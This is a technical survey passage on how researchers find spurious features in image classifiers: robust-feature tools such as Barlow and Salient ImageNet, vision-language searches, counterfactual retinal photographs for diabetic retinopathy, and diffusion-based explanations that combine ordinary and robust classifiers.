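Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, used such features to describe the photographs that a classifier gets wrong. Their tool, Barlow, works in four steps:

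1. Run every photograph through a robust ResNet-50 and record the strength of its 2,048 features.
2. Take all photographs of one class and note which ones the classifier under study gets wrong. This can be a different network, and it need not be robust.
3. Select the 20 features that carry the most information about the errors, and train a small decision tree to predict the errors from them.
4. For each feature in the tree, show a person the photographs in which it is strongest, heatmaps of where it responds, and versions of the photographs in which gradient ascent has strengthened it.

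An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of the photographs of purses. It misclassified 41.8% of those in which one feature was weak, which accounted for 64% of all the errors. The heatmaps and the pictures in which the feature had been strengthened showed that it was a buckle. Since a buckle is often part of a purse, Singla and colleagues call the feature overemphasised rather than spurious. A dog collar is more clearly spurious. The network's predictions of "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, were wrong 20.9% of the time overall and 31.8% of the time when the collar feature was weak.

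They ran Barlow on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They looked for groups of images with an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the class average and containing more than a fifth of the class's errors. With a single split, the tree found such a group in 59.6% of classes for the ordinary network. With up to three splits in a row, it found one in 90.0%, although a deeper tree is also more likely to find one by chance.

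A feature in a decision tree is useful only if someone can say what it stands for. Crowd workers looked at 1,200 feature visualisations, almost all seen by five people, and on average found more than 800 reasonably easy to describe. Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft also used the tool, each examining two groups of photographs. One noticed that a feature used for "seat belt" seemed to detect hair. All 14 could describe the features for at least one group, but four could not do so for the other, in some cases because a single feature seemed to stand for two things, such as sky and wires.

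Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. Purses without a visible buckle may be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as an unusual shape or camera angle. An experiment like the one with the pasted watermark would have to add or remove the buckle without changing the rest of the photograph.

### Five features for every class

Barlow starts from a classifier's errors, so it misses cases where the classifier is right for the wrong reason. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) therefore selects features by how much they contribute to a class score, whether or not the answer is correct. It averages each feature's contribution over the training photographs that a robust ResNet-50 assigns to the class.

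For each of 232 classes, five crowd workers judged whether each of the five most important features belonged to the object, to a separate object or to the background. A majority placed 160 of the 1,160 features outside the object, and 93 classes had at least one such feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were outside the object.

Singla and Feizi then tested whether other classifiers depend on the regions that these features mark. For each feature, they took the 65 photographs of the class in which it was strongest and added random noise to the region where it was active. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.4% of the photographs of drakes. Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points when the noise was on a spurious region, such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when it was on part of the bird, such as the head.

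This test changes one region of a real photograph, so it is much closer to the watermark experiment than to an altered picture. The drake is a more striking example than most. In 34 of the 93 classes, accuracy dropped at least 20 points more for some spurious feature than for some feature of the object. Averaged over all classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the object. Singla and Feizi take this to mean that the networks do not distinguish between the two.

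*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes. Crowd workers judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature to be spurious, across 357 classes. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. For example, one feature, probably a mountain, was spurious for "alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski" but essential for "valley" and "volcano".

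Using a spurious feature is not always a fault. The paper gives the example of a match whose flame is so bright that it hides the stick. The flame is not part of the matchstick, but it is good evidence that one is present.

The researchers also compared 42 classifiers and found that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to spurious features. A robust network used as a guide may therefore depend on backgrounds and surrounding objects more than the network it is meant to help explain.

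The search covers only the top five features per class. Spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than higher up, so there are probably others below fifth. Singla and Feizi add that the method may miss signals that aren't tied to a specific part of the image, such as a person's gender or race. A class with no spurious features recorded in the dataset may therefore still have some.

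### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found several spurious features that the earlier search had missed. They used the same robust ResNet-50 in which Boreiko and colleagues had found the watermark, and focused on harmful spurious features, those that are enough to produce the label when the object is absent.

Instead of looking at single features, they divided the score for a class k into components:

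score for class k = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + α₃(x) + …

Each component α combines many features that tend to vary together among the training photographs of the class. If some hummingbird photographs contain a feeder and others do not, that difference can show up as one component. The researchers took the 128 components that varied most and used PGD with an l2 budget of 30 to increase each one, starting from a plain grey picture. They kept the ten whose pictures the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence.

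One of the hummingbird pictures showed a feeder and no bird. Because the picture started as a grey background, the feeder must have come from the network, whereas strengthening a feature in an existing photograph may only exaggerate something already there. About 15% of the training photographs for the class contain a visible feeder.

One machine learning researcher reviewed all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, or 45 seconds per class. A component counted as spurious only if the generated picture, the five training photographs in which it was strongest and the heatmaps all pointed to something other than the object. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained in 233 classes.

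For selected cases, the researchers then searched OpenImages, a collection of nine million photographs, and the photo site Flickr for pictures that contained the spurious feature but not the object. The robust network and three ordinary ones labelled feeders without birds "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". They even labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

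Real photographs avoid the artificial look of a pasted watermark or added noise, but they differ from one another in many ways, and the researchers deliberately collected ones that the classifiers got wrong. In the OpenImages search, they checked the 625 photographs that the robust network ranked highest for each class. All four networks gave the label "hummingbird" to 77 of these photographs that contained no hummingbird. For "freight car", there were 179 such errors. The collection shows that these errors happen in ordinary photographs, but not how common they are.

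The earlier search found no spurious features for "freight car" or "koala" and missed the feeder for "hummingbird", even though the robust network it used makes the same errors. For "hummingbird", the network's five most important features all responded to similar photographs, and none revealed the feeder. This is direct evidence that a feature can influence a classifier without appearing in the pictures that people inspect.

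Neuhaus and colleagues also developed a correction, SpuFix, which replaces a spurious component α with zero whenever it is positive, so that it can no longer raise the score. They tested it on 100 spurious features, with 75 photographs for each that contained the feature but not the object. They measured how often the network gave a higher class probability to a photograph that does contain the object than to one of these. For the robust network, this rose from 63.0% to 76.3%, while accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. The improvement is further evidence that the components contribute to the errors, but 76.3% is still well short of 100%, so other causes remain.

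### Later searches without a robust classifier

Newer searches examine models that answer questions about pictures in words, and they no longer rely on a robust classifier. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to list things that often appear alongside an object. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly they contain each cue, and the researchers compare the tested model's answers on the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking. Because the language model names each cue at the start, nobody has to interpret a strange pattern.

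One of the models they tested was Qwen3.5, released in February 2026. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, it recognised the object 97.0% of the time when the chosen cue was present and 83.3% when the cue was absent. When the object was missing, the model still reported it in 18.8% of photographs with the cue and 1.9% of those without. These are averages for the most influential cue in each class, picked from up to 32 candidates, so they do not describe the effect of a typical cue. The bird feeder also caused an older model, LLaVA, to report birds that were not there.

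Hosseini and colleagues point out that the searches with robust features had found no spurious cue for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet classes. Their method covers more classes, but it can find only cues that the language model generates. A list of things commonly seen with apples would probably include baskets and leaves but not a photo agency's watermark.

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) compared two ways of finding pictures in which a model reports an object that is not there. In the first, a language model wrote 50 descriptions per object of scenes likely to cause the mistake. In the second, the researchers started from the same descriptions and optimised the input of a diffusion model until the question-answering model answered "yes" and a separate object detector found no such object. In both versions, they then searched a huge collection of web images for similar pictures and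 kept those that caused the same mistake.

Across 380 kinds of object and three models, they found more than 950,000 such images in over 19,000 groups. For PaliGemma, one of the models, the optimised pictures led to 221,700 images and the written descriptions to 99,300. Some of the additional finds were things few people would have thought to test, such as PaliGemma reporting leopards in photographs of beads. The researchers suggest that the cause may be "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern, although the beads in these photographs were other kinds.

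## Retinal photographs and the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease

Eye specialists have outlined the signs of diabetic retinopathy on some retinal photographs, so researchers can check whether the search for a counterfactual changes the medically relevant areas. By contrast, when a classifier responds to a bird feeder, a person has to judge whether the feeder belongs to the class "hummingbird".

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, according to Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*. Clinics screen for it with fundus photographs, colour pictures of the retina taken through the pupil. Graders look for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in vessel walls that appear as red dots),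 haemorrhages, hard exudates (yellowish deposits) and soft exudates (pale, blurred patches). The five grades are none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, the stage at which new vessels grow.

### The cost of robust training in screening

A screening error can leave a patient untreated or send a healthy person to a specialist unnecessarily. In *Visual Explanations for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy from Retinal Fundus Images*, Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022) call the usual loss of accuracy from robust training unacceptable in medicine. They looked for a way to avoid this loss while keeping the readable images that robust training produces.

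They took photographs from a public competition on the website Kaggle and kept the 45,923 that passed an automatic quality check. They then left out the 3,598 mild cases, because clinicians and networks are often unsure about them. This made the task easier than real screening, since the classifier only had to separate healthy eyes from those with moderate or worse disease.

They trained one ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and another with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training:

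minimise over θ:  E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ −log p(y | x) + β · max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of KL( p(· | x + δ), p(· | x) ) ]

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered photographs. In the second, KL measures how much the predicted probabilities change under attack, and β sets how heavily to penalise that change. They used β = 6 and ε = 0.25, a twelfth of the ε used to train the MIT group's ImageNet network.

Their solution was to average the two networks' probabilities:

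p(k | x) = ½ · [ p_ordinary(k | x) + p_robust(k | x) ]

The table gives the results on the Kaggle test photographs and on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy eyes. The attack can change a photograph by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.1, which is less than a tenth of a brightness level per colour value if the change is spread evenly.

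| Classifier | Accuracy, Kaggle | Balanced accuracy, Kaggle | Under attack, Kaggle | Accuracy, Messidor | Under attack, Messidor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 85.8% | 15.2% | 89.5% | 20.6% |
| Robust | 78.4% | 71.6% | 66.6% | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| Average of both | 89.7% | 85.2% | 19.4% | 87.9% | 24.4% |

The robust network, with an accuracy of 78.4% on the Kaggle photographs, is too inaccurate for clinical use. About 80% of the Kaggle photographs in the two classes show healthy eyes, so a program that labelled every photograph healthy would be slightly more accurate, although its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. The averaged classifier is about as accurate as the ordinary network on the Kaggle photographs and slightly less accurate on Messidor.

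Averaging hardly improves robustness, however. If an attacker uses invisible noise to push the ordinary network's confidence in the wrong class to nearly 100%, the average is close to 50%, and a little support from the robust network is enough to change the decision. But an average of 99% requires at least 98% from each network. A search for very high confidence therefore has to raise the robust network's confidence too, which probably explains why the averaged classifier's pictures are readable.

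The smallest change that flips the averaged classifier's decision is usually invisible. A budget of 0.1 is enough for most photographs, while the Euclidean pictures in the study use a budget sixty times larger, 6. Those pictures show what makes both networks confident.

### Adding and removing lesions

Boreiko and colleagues altered the photographs with the same search they ran on ImageNet, but left the pixels outside the eye unchanged. They kept the l1.5 and l2 distances and added l4, which penalises large changes to single values more heavily than either. With an l4 budget of 0.2, no colour value can change by more than a fifth of the brightness range. If all values change equally, each can change by about 2.6 levels out of 255.

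They first altered photographs of diseased eyes to raise the classifier's confidence in the "diseased" label. The l1.5 changes were concentrated in a few places and looked like a cartoon of the disease. The l4 pictures looked much more natural, and even had new lesions where the original had none. No image generator was involved, which suggests that the classifier has learned what such lesions look like.

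Pushing the same photographs towards "healthy" smoothed out the main lesions. In one photograph, the search did not change an artefact near the optic nerve, and the researchers concluded that the classifier does not use it. That conclusion is weaker than the one about lesions, because a search can leave out a feature that the classifier uses, as the missing shark cages showed. The search also often covered lesions with artificial blood vessels, which can make the classifier rate a photograph as healthy even if it does not resemble a healthy retina. Some l1.5 and l2 pictures also had yellow spots.

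The case closest to the loan example is a diseased eye that the classifier wrongly called healthy with 69% confidence. Changing the photograph within an l4 budget of 0.1 raised the confidence in "diseased" to 77%, and a budget of 0.2 raised it to 98%. A doctor could use such a series of images to find which signs of disease would have had to be clearer for the classifier to call the eye diseased.

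### Comparison with lesions marked by specialists

For a numerical check, the researchers used 81 photographs from the Indian Diabetic Retinopathy Image Dataset (IDRiD), in which two retinal specialists had marked and reviewed the four kinds of lesion pixel by pixel. They turned each altered picture into a map as follows:

1. Subtract the original photograph from the altered one.
2. Add up the sizes of the changes to red, green and blue at each pixel.
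3. Keep the 4% of pixels that changed most.
4. Divide the number of pixels that are in both the map and the specialists' markings by the number that are in at least one of them.

The result is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The researchers used 40 of the photographs to choose the 4% threshold and the budgets, and calculated the scores on the other 41.

They compared these maps with two established kinds of heatmap. Guided backpropagation traces a score back through the network, discarding negative signals. Integrated gradients add up the input gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

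| Classifier | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Altered image, l1.5 | Altered image, l2 | Altered image, l4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Robust | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Average of both | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of method. Including a robust network raised every score by more than half, while the altered images scored slightly lower than the two heatmaps. Boreiko and colleagues call the methods "on par" and consider the main advantage of altered images to be that they show how a lesion would have to change, which a heatmap cannot do.

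All the scores are low. If a map and the markings cover equal areas, a score of 0.13 means that about 23% of the highlighted pixels lie on a marked lesion, compared with 13% for a score of 0.07. The scores are low partly because a map that is off by a pixel or two can completely miss a small lesion such as a microaneurysm. Microaneurysms make up only 1% of the marked pixels in IDRiD, as Van Craenendonck and colleagues point out, so the score hardly reflects the earliest signs of disease.

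They therefore divided each photograph into a 10 by 10 grid, gave microaneurysms extra weight, and counted how many of the 15 most highlighted squares were also among the 15 with the most disease marked in them. Ten heatmap methods on three ordinary networks scored between 0.21 and 0.51, so even the best combination missed about half of the most diseased squares. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Interpretability of Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnostic Models*, also found that agreement with marked lesions depends greatly on the network's design.

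The averaged classifier has the same scores as the robust network in every column. Its explanations may therefore come mainly from the robust network, while its accuracy comes mainly from the ordinary one. In that case, a doctor who used it would see explanations drawn mainly from a network that misclassifies more than a fifth of the Kaggle photographs.

Even perfect agreement with the markings would not prove that the original classification was based on the lesions. Suppose a hospital with many advanced cases uses a camera that leaves a small mark on its photographs. A classifier might label one of these photographs diseased because of the mark, but adding haemorrhages could still raise the photograph's disease score. The altered picture would then show convincing lesions in the right places, and the map would match the markings, even though the original classification was based on the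 camera mark.

As with the monkey's ear, settling this would require covering only the marked lesions, and the study does not report such a test. The pictures altered towards "healthy" come close to one, but the search that made them could also change any other pixel inside the eye.

Poor agreement is just as hard to interpret. The markings cover four kinds of lesion, and a classifier could legitimately use something else, such as the shape of the vessels. The markings are also incomplete. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), three ophthalmologists marked 65 photographs, and their markings differed enough that the researchers called exhaustive marking a challenging task. Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* that nobody had yet investigated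 whether such classifiers follow the same criteria as specialists.

Djoumessi and colleagues avoid part of the problem by building the explanation into the classifier. Their network scores many small patches of the photograph separately and averages the scores, so the map of patch scores determines the answer. On IDRiD, 80.4% of the regions the network highlighted contained a marked lesion, compared with 14.0% for guided backpropagation on an ordinary ResNet-50. On the researchers' own test set, the network was almost as accurate as that ResNet-50 (90.6% against 91.4%). The design suits early retinopathy because the lesions are small and local. The map shows where the evidence is, but not how the photograph would look with a different diagnosis.

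### Retinal pictures from a diffusion model

Several of the same researchers then tried to fix the artificial-looking vessels. In a first version of this work, *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2023), they combined the classifiers with a diffusion model trained on retinal photographs. The diffusion model keeps the picture realistic while a classifier's gradient steers it towards the target class. The later version, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025), added a second study with eye specialists.

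The researchers used 92,745 photographs from EyePacs, a screening programme, and this time counted mild cases as healthy. The robust network's balanced accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 80.7% for the ordinary one. The gap in plain accuracy is much smaller (90.0% against 92.4%) because almost 90% of the test photographs belong to the healthy group.

In the first reader study, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three photographs at a time for up to 20 seconds and had to pick the artificial one. The artificial picture came from the diffusion method in half of the 80 trials and from the earlier l4 method in the other half. The ophthalmologists found 90.4% of the l4 pictures, and the AI researchers found 80.6%. The whole group found 36.3% of the diffusion pictures, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The pictures altered towards "healthy" were easier to spot than those altered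 towards "diseased", possibly because the diffusion model smooths the retina when it removes lesions.

A picture can look real without showing the intended disease, so in the second study five ophthalmologists judged whether the eye in each of 20 real and 20 altered photographs needed referral to a specialist. Their answers matched the label for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the altered ones. The label for an altered photograph was its target class.

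This result is encouraging but uncertain. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure for altered photographs could be as low as about 64%. The researchers used only altered pictures that more than five participants in the first study had taken for real, so the result applies to the most convincing pictures, not typical ones. Both studies also included some of the paper's authors as participants.

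At the chosen setting, the method failed to change the classifier's answer for 14% of the diseased photographs altered towards "healthy" and 1.4% of the healthy photographs altered towards "diseased". When the researchers used all five grades, pictures altered towards "severe" and "proliferative" usually gained only a few scattered haemorrhages, and the classifier's confidence in those grades dropped below 25%. The researchers attribute this mainly to the small number of such cases in the data. In *Ordinal Diffusion Models for Color Fundus Images*, Schmidt, Berens and Müller (2026) argue that most diffusion models wrongly treat the grades as unrelated classes, although the disease progresses continuously.

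### What the robust classifier still contributes

The robust classifier was still needed with the diffusion model. When Ilanchezian and colleagues steered the model towards "diseased" with the ordinary network alone, the lesions added to photographs of healthy eyes were hardly noticeable, whereas the robust network alone produced clear ones. For the reader studies, they combined the two by rotating the robust network's gradient until it was within 30 degrees of the ordinary network's. At 15 degrees or less, no signs of disease appeared, so the lesions depend on letting the robust gradient differ considerably from the ordinary one.

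By contrast, the ordinary network removed lesions about as well as the robust one, probably because the diffusion model was trained on many healthy retinas and tends to fill in damaged areas with normal tissue. A lesion that disappears is therefore weaker evidence about the classifier than one that appears.

The same ambiguity affected optical coherence tomography (OCT) pictures, which show the retina's layers in cross-section. In pictures altered towards "healthy", the method filled cavities with normal-looking tissue but did not restore the thickness of the retina, and ophthalmologists picked out 66.7% of these pictures. The classifier may have learned to rely on texture and ignore thickness, which would be a valuable finding. But the diffusion model may instead have been unable to make such a large change, and the researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

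In 2022, Boreiko and colleagues shared the MIT group's concern about image priors, and saw it as an advantage that their own pictures depended only on the classifier. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that using a generator means explaining one black box with another. They work with brain scans and photographs of skin. To alter a scan that the classifier labels healthy, they find a similar one that it labels diseased and identify the pixels that are enough to produce that label. They then shift a small patch of the healthy scan towards those pixel values until its label changes.

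The result does not have to look like a real tumour. Kelly and colleagues argue that someone checking a classifier needs to know whether a medically meaningless patch can change its diagnosis, and a method that only allows realistic pictures could hide this. By that standard, the artificial vessels of 2022 were useful evidence, because they showed that the classifier classified an eye as healthy when its lesion was covered. Pictures for teaching patients or students do have to look like the disease, and the diffusion method is much better suited to making them.

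## Explaining an ordinary classifier with the help of a robust one

In the retinal studies, the ordinary network was more accurate than the robust one, but its gradient alone added hardly any visible lesions. Most classifiers in use have the same problem, because their developers trained them for accuracy and not for robustness. One solution is to train a robust classifier for the same task and use counterfactual images made with it to explain the ordinary one. But the robust classifier is a different model, so these images may show features that the ordinary classifier does not use.

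### How a robust stand-in differs

On ImageNet, robust classifiers are still less accurate than ordinary ones, although the gap has almost closed on CIFAR-10. In the watermark experiment, the robust ResNet-50 was 29 percentage points less accurate than Noisy Student, so the two must have disagreed on at least 29% of the photographs. Where they disagreed, a picture from the robust network cannot explain Noisy Student's decision.

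Even a stand-in with the same accuracy could rely on other features. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, tested how much classifiers depend on the background. They took about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, such as "bird" and "truck", and had workers outline the objects. They then added random noise to either the object or the background and compared the two accuracies:

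relative foreground sensitivity = (a_background − a_object) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_background is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_object is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is their average. The denominator is the largest possible difference for that average, so the result lies between −1 and 1. A classifier that scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object has a value of 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33. Adversarially trained ResNets had lower values than ordinary ones, so they depended relatively more on the background. Lower clean accuracy does not explain this, because every network classified more than 90% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

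*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) followed this up with 20 adversarially trained ResNets and five datasets. Ten were trained with a Euclidean budget and ten with a limit on the change to each pixel value. In one dataset, objects are cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. Accuracy fell when the background came from a random photograph instead of another photograph of the same class. The drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks with a Euclidean budget, but in only five of the ten with a per-pixel limit. For a ResNet-50 with a Euclidean budget of 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

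Another dataset, Waterbirds, shows land birds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. When the background did not match, all ten robust networks trained with a Euclidean limit lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks, as did six of the ten trained with a per-pixel limit.

### Why robust training can favour backgrounds

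Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of training with a linear model. Its prediction ŷ is a weighted sum of features, with weights θ. An attacker with a budget of ε, measured in l_p distance, can make the loss as large as:

worst-case loss = E[ ( |y − ŷ| + ε · ‖θ‖_q )² ], where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The second term is the furthest that the attacker can shift the prediction. It depends on how the weights are spread over the features.

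Suppose that the shape of a bird and the water behind it always have the same value in the training data. One classifier could put a weight of 1 on the shape, and a second could put a weight of 0.5 on each feature. Their predictions on unaltered photographs are identical. But an attacker with a Euclidean budget of ε can shift the first classifier's prediction by ε and the second's by only 0.71ε, because the change has to be split between two features. With an l1 budget of ε, the second classifier's prediction shifts by at most 0.5ε. If each feature can change by up to ε separately, splitting the weight makes no difference, since the attacker can change both features by the full amount.

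Adversarial training with a Euclidean or l1 budget therefore favors a classifier that uses the water as well as the shape. A per-feature limit does so only if the background feature varies on a larger scale than the object feature, because the classifier can then use the background feature with a smaller weight. The model greatly simplifies photographs, where object and background features are not neatly separate, but it fits the pattern in the experiments.

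Boreiko and colleagues got much better ImageNet counterfactuals from a network trained with a Euclidean limit on perturbations than from one trained with a per-pixel limit. But Euclidean training also increases reliance on backgrounds the most. A shark cage or a patch of grass in a picture from a robust stand-in may therefore reflect a weakness that the ordinary classifier doesn't share.

Whether robust networks suffer more than ordinary ones depends on how the photographs change. On ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar damage, the robust networks of Moayeri and colleagues lost accuracy roughly in proportion to their lower clean accuracy. They did worse than that proportion would predict on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places and positions. An overall score also hides differences between kinds of damage. Adversarial training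 helps with fine-grained noise but makes classifiers more sensitive to smooth changes across the whole picture, such as fog or a change in contrast. In one comparison, it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. A robust stand-in might therefore produce a counterfactual that changes a photograph's haze or contrast, even if that change would not affect the ordinary classifier.

### Small changes that a robust classifier ignores

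A robust classifier used as a stand-in can also ignore features that the ordinary classifier is right to use. Adversarial training keeps an image's label the same for every change within a set size limit. If a change within that limit turns one thing into another, as when a short stroke turns a 1 into a 7, the training teaches the robust classifier to ignore it.

*Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (Yeats, Darwin and colleagues, 2024) looked for such changes in CIFAR-10 and in photographs of house numbers. The study made its pictures without a classifier, using a diffusion model that had learned the classes from labelled images. For each of 10,000 training images, the model generated two nearby variants for every class, a total of 200,000. Ordinary classifiers usually assigned the variants to their intended class. Robust classifiers often gave them the original image's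 label, and more often as the training budget increased. Robust classifiers were also less confident about training images that had close variants in other classes. Distance to the variants accounted for 39% of the variation in confidence on CIFAR-10 and 24% on house numbers.

On house numbers, many variants were at a distance of about 1 from the original, and adversarial training failed completely with budgets of 0.5 or more. At 0.5, the allowed changes around an image and around such a variant begin to meet, so the same picture can have two correct labels. Yeats and colleagues suggest that this may be why training failed. Their result is compatible with the finding in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real test sets contain no near-identical pictures with different labels, because a diffusion model can generate images that nobody has photographed.

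The evidence is limited because an ordinary classifier judged whether the variants belonged to their new classes, and it might have responded to invisible patterns instead of meaningful changes. On house numbers, the researchers also found that the diffusion model had failed to make the intended change in some variants. They tested only one network design, one attack and Euclidean distance. Still, people can see many of the changes, unlike typical adversarial noise, and a robust stand-in would leave these visible changes out of its explanations.

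### Steering a diffusion model with two gradients

A robust classifier can also help without replacing the ordinary one. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* combines the gradients of both and uses a diffusion model to keep the picture realistic. The later retinal work adapted this method. For ImageNet, it works as follows:

1. Add noise to the photograph until it is halfway to pure noise. The full process has 200 steps, so this is step 100.
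2. Use the diffusion model to estimate what the noisy picture would look like without noise. Ordinary classifiers have not learned to recognise noisy pictures, so they receive this estimate instead.
3. Compute the gradient of the target class score for the ordinary classifier, v, and for the robust one, w.
4. If w is more than 30° away from v, rotate it until it is exactly 30° away.
5. Let the diffusion model remove a little noise. At the same time, shift the picture along the rotated gradient and back towards the original photograph, using l1 distance.
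6. Repeat from the second step until no noise is left.

The diffusion model learned from ImageNet photographs without their labels. It can draw a cheetah, but the information about which class the user wants has to come from the two classifiers.

The rotation in the fourth step is a projection onto a cone, the set of all directions within an angle α of v:

w⊥ = w − (⟨w, v⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩) · v

u = cos α · v / ‖v‖ + sin α · w⊥ / ‖w⊥‖

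projected gradient = ⟨u, w⟩ · u

Angle brackets denote the dot product. The first line removes the component of w along v. The second builds a unit vector u on the edge of the cone, and the third scales it. If w is already inside the cone, it stays unchanged. Unless the two gradients strongly oppose each other, a small step along the result raises the ordinary classifier's score, but it does not necessarily raise the robust classifier's score.

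The formula also shows how much each classifier contributes. When the projection rotates w, a fraction cos²α of the result's squared length lies along the ordinary gradient, and the remaining sin²α lies at right angles to it. At 30°, these fractions are 75% and 25%. The gradients of two different networks are probably much more than 30° apart on most photographs, so this split should be typical.

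By that measure the ordinary classifier has the larger share, but the visible features seem to depend on the other 25%. When the researchers steered the diffusion model with only the gradient of a Swin Transformer, an ordinary classifier, the pictures hardly changed. The Swin Transformer still classified an altered picture of a ladybird as a weevil with 99% confidence. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* also reports that averaging the gradient over several altered copies of the picture did not solve the problem. With the projection, the ladybird took on visible features of a weevil, and the confidence was again 99%.

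The researchers tried angles from 1° to 50°. The robust network supplies at most 7% of the squared length at angles up to 15°, and 59% at 50°. Features of the target class often failed to appear at 15° or less, but they appeared in all the test images at 30°. The researchers chose 30° rather than a larger angle to stay as close as possible to the classifier they wanted to explain.

### What the user study tested

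Twenty machine learning researchers judged the new pictures alongside pictures from two earlier methods, the l1.5 search of Boreiko and colleagues and Blended Diffusion. Blended Diffusion is a picture-editing method that also steers a diffusion model with a classifier. As in the earlier study with 18 people, participants could mark several pictures or none.

| Judgement | New diffusion method | l1.5 search | Blended Diffusion |
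|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful features of the target class | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Subtle but understandable changes | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

Blended Diffusion got the highest score for realism partly because it sometimes left the photograph almost unchanged. When it was supposed to turn a siamang, a kind of gibbon, into a gorilla, 80% of participants found the result realistic but only 20% saw meaningful features of a gorilla.

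The new method was better than the l1.5 search at showing the target class, but it changed the photographs more. The average Euclidean distance from the original was 48, compared with 26 for the l1.5 search. Someone who wants a small change might still prefer the older method.

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* used the same robust ResNet-50 for all three methods in its study because the l1.5 search works only with a robust classifier. It left out the projection, so the participants never saw a picture made by combining two classifiers. The study therefore does not show that the method can explain ordinary classifiers. The evidence for that consists of example pictures and the networks' confidence.

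### Whose features appear in the picture

A gorilla could appear in one of these pictures for three reasons. The ordinary classifier may respond to the gorilla's face. The robust classifier may respond to the face while invisible noise changes the ordinary one's prediction. Or the diffusion model may turn a few dark patches into a gorilla because it has learned what gorillas look like.

The researchers tested part of this by pairing each of three ordinary classifiers with each of three robust ones (a ResNet-50 and two transformers) and making pictures with every pair. For a given ordinary classifier, swapping the robust one changed the pictures little more than changing only the random noise did. This suggests that the peculiarities of any one robust network have little influence on the pictures. But the test cannot rule out the influence of features that all three robust networks share,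 such as a reliance on backgrounds, and it did not measure the influence of the diffusion model.

The diffusion method again produced text-like marks on Granny Smith apples when it used the robust ResNet-50 alone. The marks disappeared when the same network only helped to explain two ordinary networks, a Swin Transformer and a ConvNeXt. A feature of the robust network therefore does not necessarily appear in the counterfactual image when that network helps to explain another classifier.

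The missing text is harder to interpret for the ordinary networks. Both had first trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, which the researchers suggest may have weakened the link between text and apples. But Noisy Student also had a much larger training set, and a pasted watermark still misled it. Testing the Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt on photographs with the watermark pasted on would settle the question. If the watermark misled them too, the method would have missed a feature they use.

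For other classes, similar spurious features appeared with all the networks, though not in every picture. Changing a photograph towards "bee" added flowers rather than a bee, and changing one towards "tiger cat" added a tiger's face. This may be because flowers are often much larger than the bee in the training photographs of bees, and the "tiger cat" class contains photographs of actual tigers. But the robust network learned from the same photographs, so the added flowers alone don't show that the ordinary networks rely on flowers. Testing the ordinary networks on photographs of flowers without bees could show whether they do.

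### Filtering the changes instead of adding a classifier

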